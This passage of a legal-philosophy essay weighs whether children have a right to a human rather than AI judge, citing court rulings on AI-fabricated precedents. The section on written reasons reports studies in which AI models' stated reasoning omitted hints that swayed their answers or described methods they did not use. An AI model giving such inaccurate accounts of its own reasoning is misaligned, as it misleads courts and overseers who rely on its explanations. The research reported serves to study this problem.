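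Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, makes a more general objection. He accepts that role-reversibility is necessary for democratic government while humans are the judges. But he sees it as a formal ideal that serves further ends, which AI judges might achieve by other means. For example, making judges live under the law they apply may be partly meant to stop them from being careless or cruel. Software has no comfort of its own to protect, and a court could test it for cruelty before using it.

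A possible reply, from Henderson and Brennan-Marquez's sequel, is that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, and that nobody can automate mercy even in principle. A judge who remembers being a foolish fifteen-year-old may well go easier on one. But mercy is a poor foundation for a right because, as Huq points out, it is discretionary and nobody has a claim to it. In care proceedings, mercy towards a parent who fractured a baby's skull may also endanger the baby.

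### Someone who can answer for the decision

In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, the philosopher Tasioulas (2024) suggests that the missing quality is the judge's ability to act on reasons. He is replying to writers who think only the result matters. One of them, the American law professor Eugene Volokh, would let software replace judges if its written judgments persuaded a panel of expert lawyers at least as well as human judges' do.

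Tasioulas sees rational autonomy as an important part of human dignity. This is the ability to step back from one's desires and from the pressure of others, weigh the reasons for and against an action, and act on the result. Law respects this ability when it gives people clear rules in advance to take into account, and when officials then apply those rules. Tasioulas argues that a decision-maker without rational autonomy can't fully respect it in others.

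Tasioulas illustrates the point with two doctors from Plato's *Laws*. The slave doctor, who has learned by trial and error, prescribes without listening or explaining, "with all the arrogance of a tyrant", and hurries off to the next patient. The free doctor studies the disease, learns from the patient, explains the treatment and doesn't begin until the patient agrees. They might prescribe the same medicine, but the free doctor treats the patient as a partner. Tasioulas compares the slave doctor to a machine-learning system that has learned patterns from past cases.

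The comparison is dated. Tasioulas first gave the argument in a 2021 lecture, and he had in mind systems that sort cases by statistical pattern. Unlike Plato's slave doctor, a language model can explain itself at length, answer follow-up questions and change its ruling when it gets a better argument. But Tasioulas also makes a point that doesn't depend on the technology. A human judge commits to following the law, to making decisions that fit it, and to this particular decision as the one the law requires. The losing side can therefore hold the judge answerable, which Tasioulas thinks is valuable even to people who believe the judge got it wrong. He says the difference would remain even if an AI system's legal reasons produced its decision. A chatbot can say that it takes responsibility, but it has no career to lose and no conscience to appeal to.

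This argument applies to a sixteen-year-old who is refusing treatment and to B's parents, who need to know what the law expects of them. It applies poorly to B, because she can't yet weigh reasons or plan around a rule, and even the free doctor would treat a baby without her consent. If the state owed this kind of respect only to people who can reason, it would not owe it to babies.

The argument can be repaired by requiring less of the child and more of the judge. A baby can't discuss her treatment any more than a car can discuss its repairs. But a good paediatrician, unlike a mechanic, is treating a patient whose life can go well or badly. The paediatrician understands this and has reason to feel guilty after a careless mistake. The baby can benefit from that attitude without being able to return it. On the repaired version, respect for B requires someone who can grasp what the decision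 will do to her and who takes responsibility for making it. Tasioulas doesn't argue for this himself, since his chapter deals with appeal judges who apply the law to given facts.

### The moral side of deciding about people

Solove and Matsumi argue against the common claim that humans judge so badly that machines must be an improvement. They think machines decide in a fundamentally different way and shouldn't be pictured as human judges with the bias removed. Decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms aren't yet ready to handle and perhaps never will be. Algorithms also often rely too much on what can be counted. That may be fine for forecasting the weather, but much of what matters in a person's life is hard to quantify. This last objection is stronger against risk scores than against language models, which can read a social worker's description of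 how a mother comforts her child.

Most of these points concern the quality of decisions, and the argument from dignity seems unable to use them because it assumes a correct outcome. If the software got B's case right, whatever it overlooked did no harm. But sometimes no outcome is correct until someone makes a value judgment, such as how to weigh security against school for the nine-year-old girl in the invented custody case. A judge who settles that question takes a moral position on this girl's life after considering her. If software settles it, either an official or developer took the position in advance, for thousands of children at once, or nobody consciously took one.

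Legislatures also decide for people they have never met, usually without wronging anyone. A law that no child under ten can stand trial treats every nine-year-old the same, which seems fair. But the best interests standard entitles each child to an individual assessment, and giving security the same weight in every case partly denies her that. This version of the argument is therefore strong when a court is choosing between homes, but very weak when it is deciding whether a skull fracture came from a fall.

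### Huq's case against the right

Huq's 2020 article, published before ChatGPT, is about government bodies that use machine learning to grant benefits or impose coercion, as in welfare, bail and sentencing. He considers four possible foundations for a right to a human decision and rejects them all.

Huq starts with accuracy. The law doesn't promise everyone a correct decision, only a system that keeps the risk of error acceptably low. He argues that machines often make fewer mistakes than people at tasks both can do. He cites research on domestic violence defendants which estimated that relying on machine forecasts could cut the share of released defendants who reoffend from 20% to 10%. He sees a serious problem of equality when the mistakes fall more heavily on one race or sex, but says that going back to judges who make more mistakes would not solve it.

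Huq next challenges the argument based on people's interest in taking part and giving their reasons. He argues that an impersonal decision might leave them with more dignity, because a busy judge may rank them in minutes, listen to their failings in public, and dislike them for bad reasons or for none. He admits in a footnote that he may have no complete answer to the legal theorist T. R. S. Allan, who holds that the law has a moral claim on citizens' allegiance because it treats them as equals with moral responsibility. Huq says only that he isn't convinced that a legitimate state must involve each person in its decisions. This is a significant gap, because Allan's claim is close to Tasioulas's.

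The more practical reason for taking part is that people know things about their own cases. Huq discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was denied housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. One conscientious person looked into it and found the mistake. But Huq argues that with a right to human review, people with money or confidence would appeal more often, some of them without a good case, and reviewers would introduce new errors. When US federal judges gained more freedom to depart from sentencing guidelines in 2005, the differences between their sentences grew sharply and in some places almost doubled. Huq would rather fix the system for everyone. In child protection, however, later improvements do little for a child who has already lost her home.

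Huq then considers whether machine decisions are objectionable in themselves, because they lack reasons or treat people as members of a group. He answers that governments do many things without giving reasons, and that a machine's designers build their reasons into it beforehand. He also doesn't object to predictions from group data, which are also used to justify seat belt laws.

Huq finds blame for a past act a harder case. He imagines a laptop whose screen is blue nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue now because it usually is, while a friend believes it because she is looking at it. If the screen were red, the friend would know and the owner wouldn't. Huq grants that a court needs evidence like the friend's to deter people, since punishing them on averages gives nobody a reason to behave better. But he says deterrence is the state's concern and gives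 the individual no grounds for complaint.

That reply is inadequate for a case like B's. Suppose a court found that her parents had handled her carelessly only because most fractures of this kind come from careless handling. They could object that the court was blaming them for what other parents had done, and this objection has nothing to do with deterrence. But they would be demanding evidence about themselves, which software could also have, so even a successful objection would not establish a right to a human judge.

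Finally, Huq looks at effects on society. Human decisions slow the use of state power, and machines may give more power to governments and companies that already have plenty. He shares these worries but doubts that individuals could fix the problem by each insisting on a human decision.

Huq also opposes using machines for decisions that depend on something no measurement captures, or that have an ethical element, as many court decisions do. By those standards, no machine should choose between homes for B. His article gives much more support to tools that predict reoffending. But he presents these limits as technical, holding "at least until it is possible to settle morals by machine". A child could not claim them as a right, and they would lapse if the technology overcame them.

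Huq tentatively proposes replacing the right to a human decision with a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. In statistics, a risk score is well calibrated if, for example, about 30% of children with a score of 30% come to harm. Huq also requires that the system avoid flawed training data, meet its industry's usual performance standards, and respect due process, privacy and equality. He leaves the details for later work. A child could use this right to challenge a program trained only on data about children who stayed at home. She would need it even with a human judge, because a conscientious judge can't do much with a bad score. The two rights are therefore compatible, although Huq offers his as the better option where machines are suitable.

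### Support for a new right

In *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, the American law professor Cary Coglianese calls Huq's analysis the most systematic available. He agrees that actual machines should be compared with actual people, faults included. He adds that many people already like dealing with machines. An American company advertises that its app makes it easy to sell a car, and eBay customers who use its automated dispute process are apparently more likely to come back than customers who never had a dispute. Coglianese thinks calls for human decisions may eventually give way, at least in some areas, to calls for a right to machine decisions. His point about people who wait years for an overloaded agency also applies to family courts, but his shopping examples don't, because a buyer with a faulty camera wants a refund and doesn't much care who approves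 it.

Whether people have a moral right to a human decision is a separate question from whether international law is ready to recognise one. Shany (2023), in *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision*, finds that earlier human rights won acceptance through three kinds of justification: moral claims, an analysis of the problem the right would address, and broad political support. He is describing past practice and doesn't claim that new rights ought to be justified this way.

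In children's cases, the strongest part of the case for the proposed right to a human judge is its political support. Stern (2024), an Australian appeal judge, writes in *Commentary on John Tasioulas, The Rule of Algorithm* that most jurisdictions seem to believe strongly that AI should not replace judicial decisions for now. European data protection law already limits fully automated decisions, and in 2022 the White House proposed letting people opt out of automated systems where appropriate. The analysis of the problem is weaker, since no court is known to have let a machine decide where a child lives, though a right could still be worth having before the harm occurs. The dispute is over the moral claims, and political support can't settle them, because a government may favour human judges just to please its lawyers.

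### Neglect, error and habit

Huq's complaint about hurried judges applies to every version of the argument, because human courts also treat people as files. Human adults kept Jon's contact sessions going, for example. A defender can reply that those adults failed in a duty they were able to perform. It makes sense to tell a judge, "You should have thought about what this was doing to him", and a decent judge will feel the force of it. Saying the same to a program is really a complaint to its makers. This reply explains why a careless judge does wrong, but it doesn't help a child whose judge could perform that duty and doesn't.

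A more serious objection is that dignity may itself require the more accurate decision-maker. Suppose, with invented numbers, that judges make the wrong order in 100 of 1,000 care cases and software would do so in 60. Keeping the judges then means 40 more wrong orders. Some of the children affected will go back to parents who hurt them, and others will lose their families for no good reason. It is hard to tell such a child that the court chose the worse method out of respect for her. If the gap were a single case in 1,000, insisting on a human would be easier to defend. The argument from dignity shows at most that a machine's decision wrongs people in one way, and leaves open how many bad placements are worth accepting to avoid that wrong.

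Henderson and Brennan-Marquez would keep humans in some roles even if that meant many more errors. Their view is more plausible when a jury tries an adult, because the jurors and the defendant, as citizens, share both the power to judge and the risk of being misjudged. In care proceedings, most of the harm from errors would fall on children, who have no share in that power. For now the 40 cases are hypothetical, since nobody has shown that software makes better care decisions than judges.

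Huq also suggests that the intuition may fade. What feels dehumanising today may seem ordinary to the next generation, and the demand for a human judge may turn out to be little more than a matter of taste. Re and Solow-Niederman give a reason to expect this, predicting that AI adjudication will itself shift what people want from courts, away from moral judgment in the individual case and towards "codified justice", with its emphasis on efficiency and uniformity.

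If they are right, later generations' contentment with AI judges will be weak evidence that nobody lost anything, because the AI judges will have helped to produce that contentment. In a 1961 survey at a Chicago hospital, about 90% of doctors preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer, and many patients put up with this. Most people now think those patients had a right to know, so people's acceptance of a practice is little proof that it respects their rights. But defenders of human judges can't rely on how people feel now either. They need a reason that would still hold for someone who didn't find an AI judge odd.

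The repaired version of Tasioulas's argument comes closest to providing one, because whether anyone who understands what is at stake has taken responsibility for B's future doesn't depend on what people are used to. It also covers a two-year-old, which role-reversibility does only weakly, and it doesn't reduce to a claim about accuracy. It is most convincing for the choice between homes, where Solove and Matsumi's concern also applies, because someone has to take a moral position on one child's life. It is less convincing for how B's skull broke, where a family's main interest is in the truth.

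This version of the argument has some unwelcome consequences. A large enough gain in accuracy could outweigh it, so it supports a weaker right to a human judge than many of its defenders want. It would allow an AI judge if an AI system ever became able to understand what it was doing to a child and to answer for it. It also counts against some human decisions, because a judge who signs a draft order without reading it has not taken responsibility for the child either.

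## Reasons, responsibility and appeal

A judge can claim to have taken responsibility for a child without having done so, and nobody can observe her thoughts to check. Courts therefore rely on what other people can see. A judge must reach the decision herself, give the reasons that produced it, answer for any misconduct, and accept correction from a higher court.

One of these can be missing while the others are present. Suppose a judge lets her clerk decide a custody case and signs the result. The parents get reasons and can appeal, but the judge never decided their case. Suppose another judge rules against a father because she dislikes his accent, but writes that his flat is too small. She made the decision herself, but the father will waste his appeal arguing about the size of the flat because she didn't give her real reason.

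Software can write reasons for every ruling at almost no cost, but reasons help the losing side only if they are genuine. In July 2026, courts in South Africa and India dealt with judgments that cited nonexistent law.

### Two children's school and an imaginary precedent

The High Court of South Africa's *FJL v TGO* (2026) is about the schooling of a boy of 13 and his younger sister. When their parents divorced in 2019, the father agreed to pay for private schools. He stopped paying in March 2025, and the school ended the children's enrolment in October. In November he asked the High Court in Johannesburg to move them to a public school that would teach them in Afrikaans, although all their lessons had been in English. Both children wanted to stay.

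An acting judge, a practising lawyer who sits as a judge for a limited period, refused the father's request and ordered that the children stay at their school. In March 2026 the same judge denied the father permission to appeal and put the order into effect while the father asked a higher court for that permission. South African law gave him an automatic appeal against the decision to put the order into effect, and three judges heard that appeal in May.

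Shortly before the hearing, the father's lawyers gave the court a list of 11 discrepancies in the acting judge's March judgment, though the table in the High Court's ruling has 12 entries. The mother's lawyers and the senior librarian of the Johannesburg Society of Advocates agreed that the list was accurate. The acting judge had given the wrong references for some real cases, and had cited others correctly but attributed to them passages from elsewhere. The judgment also cited a case that did not exist, "Lubbe v Volkswagon SA", in five paragraphs. It credited some of the faulty references to the mother's junior advocate, who had supplied none of them.

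All three judges upheld the order on 31 July 2026. Judge Wright, with whom Judge Mahosi agreed, thought it was correct because moving the children in the middle of the school year would disrupt their lives, while the father was wealthy and would suffer no irreparable harm. Wright declined to discuss AI, seeing no need to.

Judge Opperman agreed with the order but wrote separately. She considered AI the most plausible explanation, certainly for the Lubbe case, but she made no finding that the acting judge had used it, partly because he had not yet had a chance to explain himself. Section 34 of the South African Constitution gives everyone the right to have a legal dispute decided "by the application of law" in a fair public hearing before a court or another independent and impartial tribunal. Opperman wrote that the names of non-existent cases are not law, because other people must be able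 to find the law and check it. She then reconsidered the father's appeal using genuine authorities and reached the same result as the acting judge.

In paragraph 66 she added that she would have found a breach of the father's rights under section 34 if she had been able to conclude that AI had generated the reasoning and that "the true decision maker was a machine". *The right to a human judge*, a commentary by the South African law firm Webber Wentzel, describes this as apparently the first statement by a South African judge that adjudication by machine would be unconstitutional. But it doesn't bind later courts, because it comes from one judge out of three and the case did not depend on it.

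Section 34 does not mention human beings. Webber Wentzel base their argument for human judges on other parts of the Constitution, which say that a fit and proper "woman or man" may become a judicial officer and that judges must take an oath. This is a strong legal argument in South Africa, but it is less useful for deciding whether a country writing a new constitution should include the same words.

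### When a ruling is no decision at all

The Supreme Court of India set a much stricter rule in *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd. and Another* (2 July 2026). A bank had asked an insolvency tribunal in Mumbai to open proceedings against a company that had guaranteed another company's loan. The tribunal agreed, relying on six precedents. Three of the references led to no case, and a fourth led to a different one. The other two were correct, but the paragraphs the tribunal quoted do not appear in those judgments. The bank said its lawyers had cited none of this material and the tribunal had found it through its own research. An appeal tribunal repeated all six references in 2025 without noticing the errors.

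The Supreme Court held that a ruling based on fake AI-generated precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law", whether or not the fake material affected the outcome. It cancelled both rulings without considering who deserved to win. The first tribunal must decide the case again, preferably within two weeks. The judges want courts to adopt AI, with a human in control at every stage, but they fear that people who get used to delegating their thinking will lose the ability to tell right from wrong.

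Under a strict rule, the losing side does not have to prove that a fake precedent changed the judge's mind, which would be nearly impossible. The rule also gives judges a powerful reason to check their sources. But in a children's case, much of the harm would fall on the child. In Johannesburg, the lawyers on both sides accepted that the acting judge's errors did not make his order void. Under the Indian rule, the two children would have lost the order that protected their places at school because of someone else's carelessness. A court could reduce the harm by keeping existing arrangements in place until the new ruling, as the Indian judges did for the bank and the company.

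Opperman quoted the Indian judgment at length but corrected the reasoning herself instead of sending the case back. She could do that because the evidence about the school was all on paper. In a case like B's, where the judge learned a great deal from watching the parents give evidence, an appeal court could not simply reassess the evidence itself. It would have to choose between trusting findings from a judgment containing invented law and putting everyone through another five-day hearing. Another hearing is hard to justify if the only fault is one false reference on a minor point, but much easier to justify if the false material concerns the test for removing a child.

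### ChatGPT and an autistic boy's therapy

The Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024) concerns a Colombian judge who openly used AI. A single mother living in extreme poverty had filed a *tutela*, a fast procedure for protecting constitutional rights, asking a court to make her autistic son's health insurer waive his therapy fees and pay for his transport. The first judge ruled in her favour in December 2022, and the insurer appealed.

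On 30 January 2023 the appeal judge confirmed the ruling. He said he would use AI to extend the arguments for his decision, and copied his four questions and ChatGPT 3.5's answers into the judgment. He asked whether an autistic child is exempt from fees for therapy, whether courts should grant claims of this kind, whether the fees are a barrier to health care, and whether the Constitutional Court had ruled favourably in similar cases. The answers to the first and last questions were yes. The other two answers were more qualified but also favoured the boy.

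The Constitutional Court reviewed the case in August 2024. It held that the judge had not violated the right to due process, because he had reached and justified his decision before he turned to ChatGPT. It also found that he had protected the family's privacy by leaving out their personal details, but had not fully met the requirements of transparency and responsibility. Colombia's judicial council, the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura (2024), explains in its guide to the ruling that copying out the questions and answers is not enough for transparency, and that some of ChatGPT's information was not entirely accurate. For example, ChatGPT attributed the exemption from fees to a 2015 law, while the Constitutional Court based it on two other laws and a decree.

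The outcome depended on whether the judge had decided the case before he used ChatGPT. Under the guide, a decision is invalid if the AI makes it and no judge evaluates the case. The Constitutional Court inferred the order from the structure of the written judgment, in which ChatGPT appears only after the judge has resolved the case. That structure is fairly weak evidence, since judges can write up their reasons in any order. The judge also testified that he had decided first. A commentary in Verfassungsblog (2023), published more than a year before the Constitutional Court's ruling, had argued that ChatGPT's answers were decisive. The answers took up two of the judgment's seven pages, and the questions covered the key legal issues. But the first judge had reached the same result without ChatGPT, so the boy would quite possibly have won anyway.

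In March 2024, Constitutional Court staff also ran an experiment in which they put the judge's questions to ChatGPT 3.5 again. In 2023 ChatGPT had told the judge that autistic children in Colombia are exempt from the fees. When a staff member asked the same question, it answered that the rules vary from country to country. When another first said he was a Colombian labour judge, it discussed Colombian law but said the exemption could depend on the type of disability and the family's finances. More than a year had passed, so software updates may explain some of the difference. Even so, an appeal court checking such a source may be unable to reproduce what the judge saw.

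The Constitutional Court ordered the judicial council, the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura, to issue guidance on generative AI within four months and to train judges. It also set out twelve principles, including transparency, human control and the rule that AI must not replace human reasoning. According to the council, judges may ask a general-purpose chatbot for descriptive information if they check the answers, but they may not ask it how to resolve a case. Two of the four questions, on whether to grant such claims and whether the fees are a barrier, seem hard to reconcile with that limit.

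The important corrections for the boy had little to do with AI. The earlier rulings covered transport only to his therapy sessions, and the Constitutional Court extended this to his other medical appointments. It also found that the insurer had granted the exemption without telling the clinics, and ordered the insurer to make sure they stopped charging him. Neither the judge nor ChatGPT had addressed these problems.

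### Whether persuasive reasons are enough

Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, rejects these courts' assumption that a person should make the decision. He would accept software as a judge if its written opinions were persuasive enough and its operators could protect it from hacking. Tasioulas was answering his view about persuasiveness. Volokh also said in a lecture, reported in Axios' *Can judging be automated?* (2018), that it would be hard to explain why anyone should prefer judges shown to produce worse work.

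*FJL v TGO* supports Volokh's argument. A program that read the file and wrote a judgment as careful as Opperman's would have served everybody better than a human judgment that cited a nonexistent case. Parents and appeal courts see the judgment but not the judge's thoughts, so it seems reasonable to assess the judgment on its own.

In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, Kieffaber (2026) gives a different reason to welcome machine judges. He imagines a new country in 2030 where human legislators write the laws and a state-run language model called Judge.AI applies them. People could ask it for a legal opinion before they act, so they would know how the law would treat them. He argues that textualists, who want judges to apply the words of a law as they stand, have to accept such a system or admit that they aren't textualists.

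Advance opinions would help a parent who wants to know whether she may take her child abroad for a month, if the law has a clear rule on this. They would help less with the best interests standard, because its wording does not determine the answer and the child's situation keeps changing. An opinion from March that a boy should live with his father might be useless by September if the father has started drinking.

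Volokh's test has a more serious weakness in children's cases, because a panel that reads only the judgment can't check its facts. If the judgment says that a mother missed an appointment because she had relapsed, the expert panel may find the reasoning excellent even if she actually missed it because her bus was late. The fake precedents also looked convincing until somebody tried to find them. A better test would give the panel the whole case file and time to check it, but each comparison would then take about as much work as deciding the case.

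Re (2024), in *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions*, predicts that persuasive judgments will become less impressive as AI makes them easier to write. He expects judges to use AI to make their rulings sound more legitimate, and the public to become more cynical to avoid being fooled. If he is right, good writing will no longer show that someone took trouble over a case. A parent who loses will have less reason to be reassured by a well-written judgment, because the court could have used AI to produce an equally well-written one for the other side.

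### Do the written reasons explain the decision?

A judgment can persuade its readers and still misdescribe how the decision was reached. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, studied this problem in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Its researchers gave AI models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at an answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured it. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the reasoning the model wrote before answering mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Explanations that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that included it.

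Suppose a case file contains a note that the social worker privately prefers the father. A model could base its decision on that note but give reasons that mention only schools and bedrooms. The mother's lawyer would then spend the appeal contesting reasons that had not affected the decision.

Another study from Anthropic in 2025 traced what happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku when it added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. But when the researchers asked how it had got 95, it described adding the ones and carrying the one, the method taught in schools. That method correctly justifies the answer, but it isn't how the model found it.

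METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, reported a more encouraging result the same year. When a hint was too complicated for a model to use without working through it in writing, the written reasoning almost always revealed that the model had used it. A model's reasoning may therefore reliably show how it handled the difficult steps in a case but leave out simple influences, such as a parent's name or accent. These studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and the rates could be quite different in a system a court might buy today.

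Human judges also give reasons that did not drive their decisions. In Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn's original experiment with the war crimes appeal, sympathy for the defendant swayed the federal judges, but in their written reasons they discussed precedent and policy and did not mention the defendant's characteristics. Presumably no judge in Louisiana cited the football team's loss as a reason for giving a teenager an extra month.

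Defenders of human judges therefore can't claim that only judges give genuine reasons. But having to write reasons can still improve a decision. Some judges say an opinion sometimes "won't write", meaning they try to justify the result they first had in mind, fail, and change it. A language model that reasons before it answers may get a similar benefit, though nobody seems to have measured how often judges or models change their results this way in children's cases.

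Written reasons are also meant both to justify a decision and to explain what caused it, and they may do the first without the second. An appeal court mainly checks whether the reasons support the order, so a sound justification is enough even if the judge thought of it after deciding. Somebody who suspects prejudice needs to know what caused the decision. This is easier to test with software, because a court could rerun a case with only the parents' names changed, as in the Czech custody study. Nobody can do this with a judge, who would remember the case. But the court could run the test only if whoever controls the software allowed it.

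### Who answers for a mistake

Losano (2026) discusses the Colombian case in *La inteligencia artificial y el derecho fundamental al juez natural* and asks whether the judge who signed an AI-written ruling or whoever created the program should be responsible for a harmful error in it. The court or ministry that chose the program could also be responsible.

Judges are the easiest to identify, but holding them to account can be difficult. Opperman thought the errors in the March judgment gave the acting judge a case of professional misconduct to answer, but she found that South African law is unclear about who should deal with it. The constitutional procedure for removing judges covers only permanent ones. Acting judges in this position are usually not reappointed, but then there is no public finding, and they can go on practising as lawyers. She therefore referred the matter to the Legal Practice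 Council, which regulates lawyers and has authority over him before, during and after his time as a judge. She also considered false citations by a judge more serious than the same mistake by a lawyer, because a lawyer's opponent can normally check the references before the court relies on them.

Human judges are less accountable in this area than defenders of human accountability sometimes suggest. Disciplining a judge does little for the family, and in many countries people cannot sue a judge for damages over a bad ruling. This immunity is meant to let judges decide cases without fearing every disappointed litigant. A child whom a court wrongly removed from home may get at most a successful appeal and an apology, and may not get even those.

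A software company may also be hard to hold liable, even though it has money and lacks a judge's immunity. Its contract is with the court or the ministry, not the child, and such contracts often limit what it has to pay. It can also argue that a judge reviewed the output and should have caught the mistake. The judge can reply that the company had promised a reliable product, and the ministry can say that it relied on both. Unless the law settles responsibility in advance, each of the three can blame the others, leaving the child to wait for a remedy.

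Colombia puts the burden mainly on the judge. According to the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura, she must be trained in using AI, verify its output, and make sure that the system learned from recent, sufficient and relevant data for Colombia. She can verify a citation in a few minutes, but she can't inspect the training data of a commercial chatbot. The Corte Constitucional itself noted that courts don't know what information ChatGPT was trained on. Applying the data requirement strictly would rule out most commercial systems. But if courts apply it loosely, judges will take the blame for faults they had no means of finding, especially since people tend to trust a machine's output too readily.

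A sensible division would make the judge responsible for what she can check and the ministry responsible for choosing and testing the system. The company would answer to the ministry for hidden defects. The child would have a claim against the state whatever went wrong, without having to find out which of the three was at fault. This arrangement could work whether AI assists a judge or replaces her, so it gives no strong reason to insist on a human. But it can't provide a particular person whom the parents can hold answerable, which matters to Tasioulas but not to Volokh.

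### The right to contest

The American law professors Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021) that people should have an individual right to challenge decisions that AI makes about them. American proposals at the time mostly relied on testing and supervising whole systems, which may improve the average decision without helping a person who has received a wrong one. European data protection law already includes a right to contest some automated decisions.

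Rights to contest a decision differ in how precise they are and in whether they cover only the procedure or also say when the person should win. When an American disputes a credit card bill, for example, federal law defines what counts as an error and gives the card company deadlines for responding. European law is much vaguer about how somebody can contest an automated decision. Family courts already have detailed rules on appeals, so people contesting an AI system's decision there would start with better protection than people contesting an automated loan decision.

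A right to contest a decision is weaker than a right to a human judge because it lets the machine decide first, but it may be more useful to a family with a specific complaint. A mother whose file wrongly records a missed appointment needs to see that entry, correct it and get a new decision. Software could reconsider her case within minutes, but the court would still need someone to find out whether she attended. It would be unwise to leave that question solely to the program that relied on the error.

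A parent can only contest what she can see. In 2017 a federal judge in Texas considered a system that rated Houston teachers on their pupils' test results. Teachers could lose their jobs because of their ratings, but they could not check their scores because the company that ran the system kept its method secret. The judge held that their due process claim could go to trial. A child's parents have at least as much at stake, and would need to know which facts the software used and its reasons, and to have a way to test how the outcome changes when a fact changes.

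When a judge uses AI privately, the parties may not know there is anything to contest. Webber Wentzel argue that this makes a right to a human judge very hard to enforce. South African judges keep their deliberations and drafts confidential, and anyone who claims that a judge let a machine decide has to overcome a presumption that judges honour their oath. Opperman had a list of undisputed errors, but this was not enough for a finding that the acting judge had used AI.

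Disclosure would help, but official guidance differs on whether judges must disclose their use of AI. Judges in England and Wales do not generally have to describe their preparatory work, including any use of AI, and New Zealand's guidance says judges need not disclose using a chatbot. The Council of Europe's December 2025 guidelines say that parties have the right to know which elements of a ruling AI helped to produce. According to press reports, a draft South African policy would require judges to disclose any material contribution by generative AI. Webber Wentzel found no binding rule anywhere that requires such disclosure, but Colombia seems to have one. Its judicial council's guide says that judges breach their legal duties if they use AI in a decision and conceal it.

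The Colombian judge's use of ChatGPT came before the Constitutional Court because he had announced it, while a colleague who quietly used the same chatbot would probably have escaped attention. A disclosure rule without some way of detecting hidden use could therefore penalise the more honest judges. Even full disclosure is of little use to someone who can't afford to act on it. The father in Johannesburg had two advocates on the appeal and a legal team that checked every reference. The autistic boy's mother was extremely poor. A selection panel passed over his case, and the Constitutional Court reviewed it only after two of its judges and the public ombudsman intervened.

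### Who controls the software

Judges can correct the powerful only if the powerful can't easily punish or replace them. Most democracies therefore give permanent judges secure jobs and salaries, so that a government can't dismiss one for returning a child whom the state wanted to keep in care. Software has no such protection. Its owner can change how it decides with an update, and may not have to tell anybody.

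A private supplier can influence the results without favouring either side. Suppose a company updates its model in a way that gives more weight to stability, and judges across the country rely on the model's draft orders. More children might stay with the parent they already live with, without any debate in parliament or approval by an appeal court. The company might not notice either, if it made the update to improve the model's answers on another subject. The Corte Constitucional raised a related worry about ChatGPT, because Colombian courts do not control its design and cannot inspect or modify its algorithm.

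Some judges want courts to own their systems instead. Opperman recorded in the High Court of South Africa that the country's judges resolved in 2026 to keep ownership and governance of the AI that courts develop, buy and use. They also want the training data to reflect South Africa's constitutional values. The Colombian Constitutional Court encouraged the judiciary to build its own platform, partly because tools that don't specialise in Colombian law may create more work than they save. A judge who uses one has to search for the information and then verify all of it.

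A court-owned system would be safer from commercial pressure, but few courts could afford to train a leading language model from scratch. Most would probably adapt one from a company or an open-source project and inherit whatever values it had learned in training. Court ownership also shifts power within the judiciary. Judges must be free from pressure by senior colleagues as well as by ministers, but whoever sets the instructions for a national system could influence thousands of cases without hearing any of them.

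Government control of the software creates the most obvious conflict of interest in care proceedings, where a public authority is asking for the order. If the ministry that funds children's services also managed the software that ruled on removals, it could reduce spending on foster care by adjusting the threshold for removal. The parents' opponent and judge would then both depend on the same budget. To influence human judges, a ministry would have to persuade or intimidate many of them individually, and one would probably complain in public.

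## Whether children have a stronger claim than adults, and who could waive it

Most of the reasons for wanting a human judge apply to adults as well. B's parents could also go unheard, be misjudged or be subject to software that a ministry controls, and they lose their daughter if the court has her adopted. Children have a stronger claim only if something about childhood makes a human judge more necessary. Adults can waive many of their rights, but a two-year-old can't, so someone has to decide whether anyone may do it for her.

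### What childhood adds

Children rarely choose to be in court, but neither do many adults. A child whose parents disagree about where she should live didn't start the case, and in England she normally isn't a party to it. B's parents were in court because the council brought a case against them, and criminal defendants don't choose to be prosecuted. People forced into court by the state or a former partner can fairly demand good treatment, whatever their age.

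The effects of a ruling may also last longer for a child. B has most of her childhood ahead of her, and an adoption would change her legal family for life. But adults face rulings that are just as final, such as deportation, and B's adoption would be as permanent for her parents as for her. High stakes are also a reason to choose the most accurate decision-maker, so if software made fewer mistakes than judges, the permanence of adoption would be an argument for using it.

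A better reason is that a child's values are still forming. When an adult is too ill to decide about treatment, a court can often ask what she would have wanted, because she has lived long enough to show it. A small child has no such history, and the home the court chooses will shape what she later cares about. A girl who grows up with her musician father may come to think that music matters more than a steady income, and might have thought the opposite if she had grown up with her mother. Nobody can settle how to weigh security against school by asking what she will want as an adult, because what she will want partly depends on the ruling. Somebody has to take a position for her, which strengthens the argument that a responsible person should do it, though only for those who already find that argument convincing.

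The strongest reason to give children a stronger claim than adults is that they depend on others to speak and appeal for them. An adult who thinks an automated ruling is wrong can take it to a human judge. In care proceedings a child has a guardian and a lawyer who can do this for her, but in most English disputes between parents she has neither. An older child can make her own application only if she knows to ask the court's permission and the judge thinks she understands enough. A right of appeal therefore protects her much less than it protects her parents, which is a good reason to have a human judge at the first hearing.

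Delay is the main argument against giving children a stronger claim to a human judge. A child can need a human judge more than an adult does and also be less able to wait for one. The same months of waiting harm a baby far more than they harm her parents, so a rule that lengthens the queue for judges hurts her most. Children and Young People's Commissioner Scotland, commenting on a draft UN document in *Draft General Comment 27 on children’s right to access to justice* (2025), welcomed the point that a remedy must be "both just and timely".

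Some adults are as dependent as children. B's parents needed intermediaries to follow their own case, and a man with advanced dementia may rely on other people for everything. A seventeen-year-old with a good lawyer, by contrast, may need little help. The stronger claim therefore comes from dependence, which is most common in childhood. A law might still use age as the test because it is easier to check than a person's understanding.

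### What the UN Committee has written

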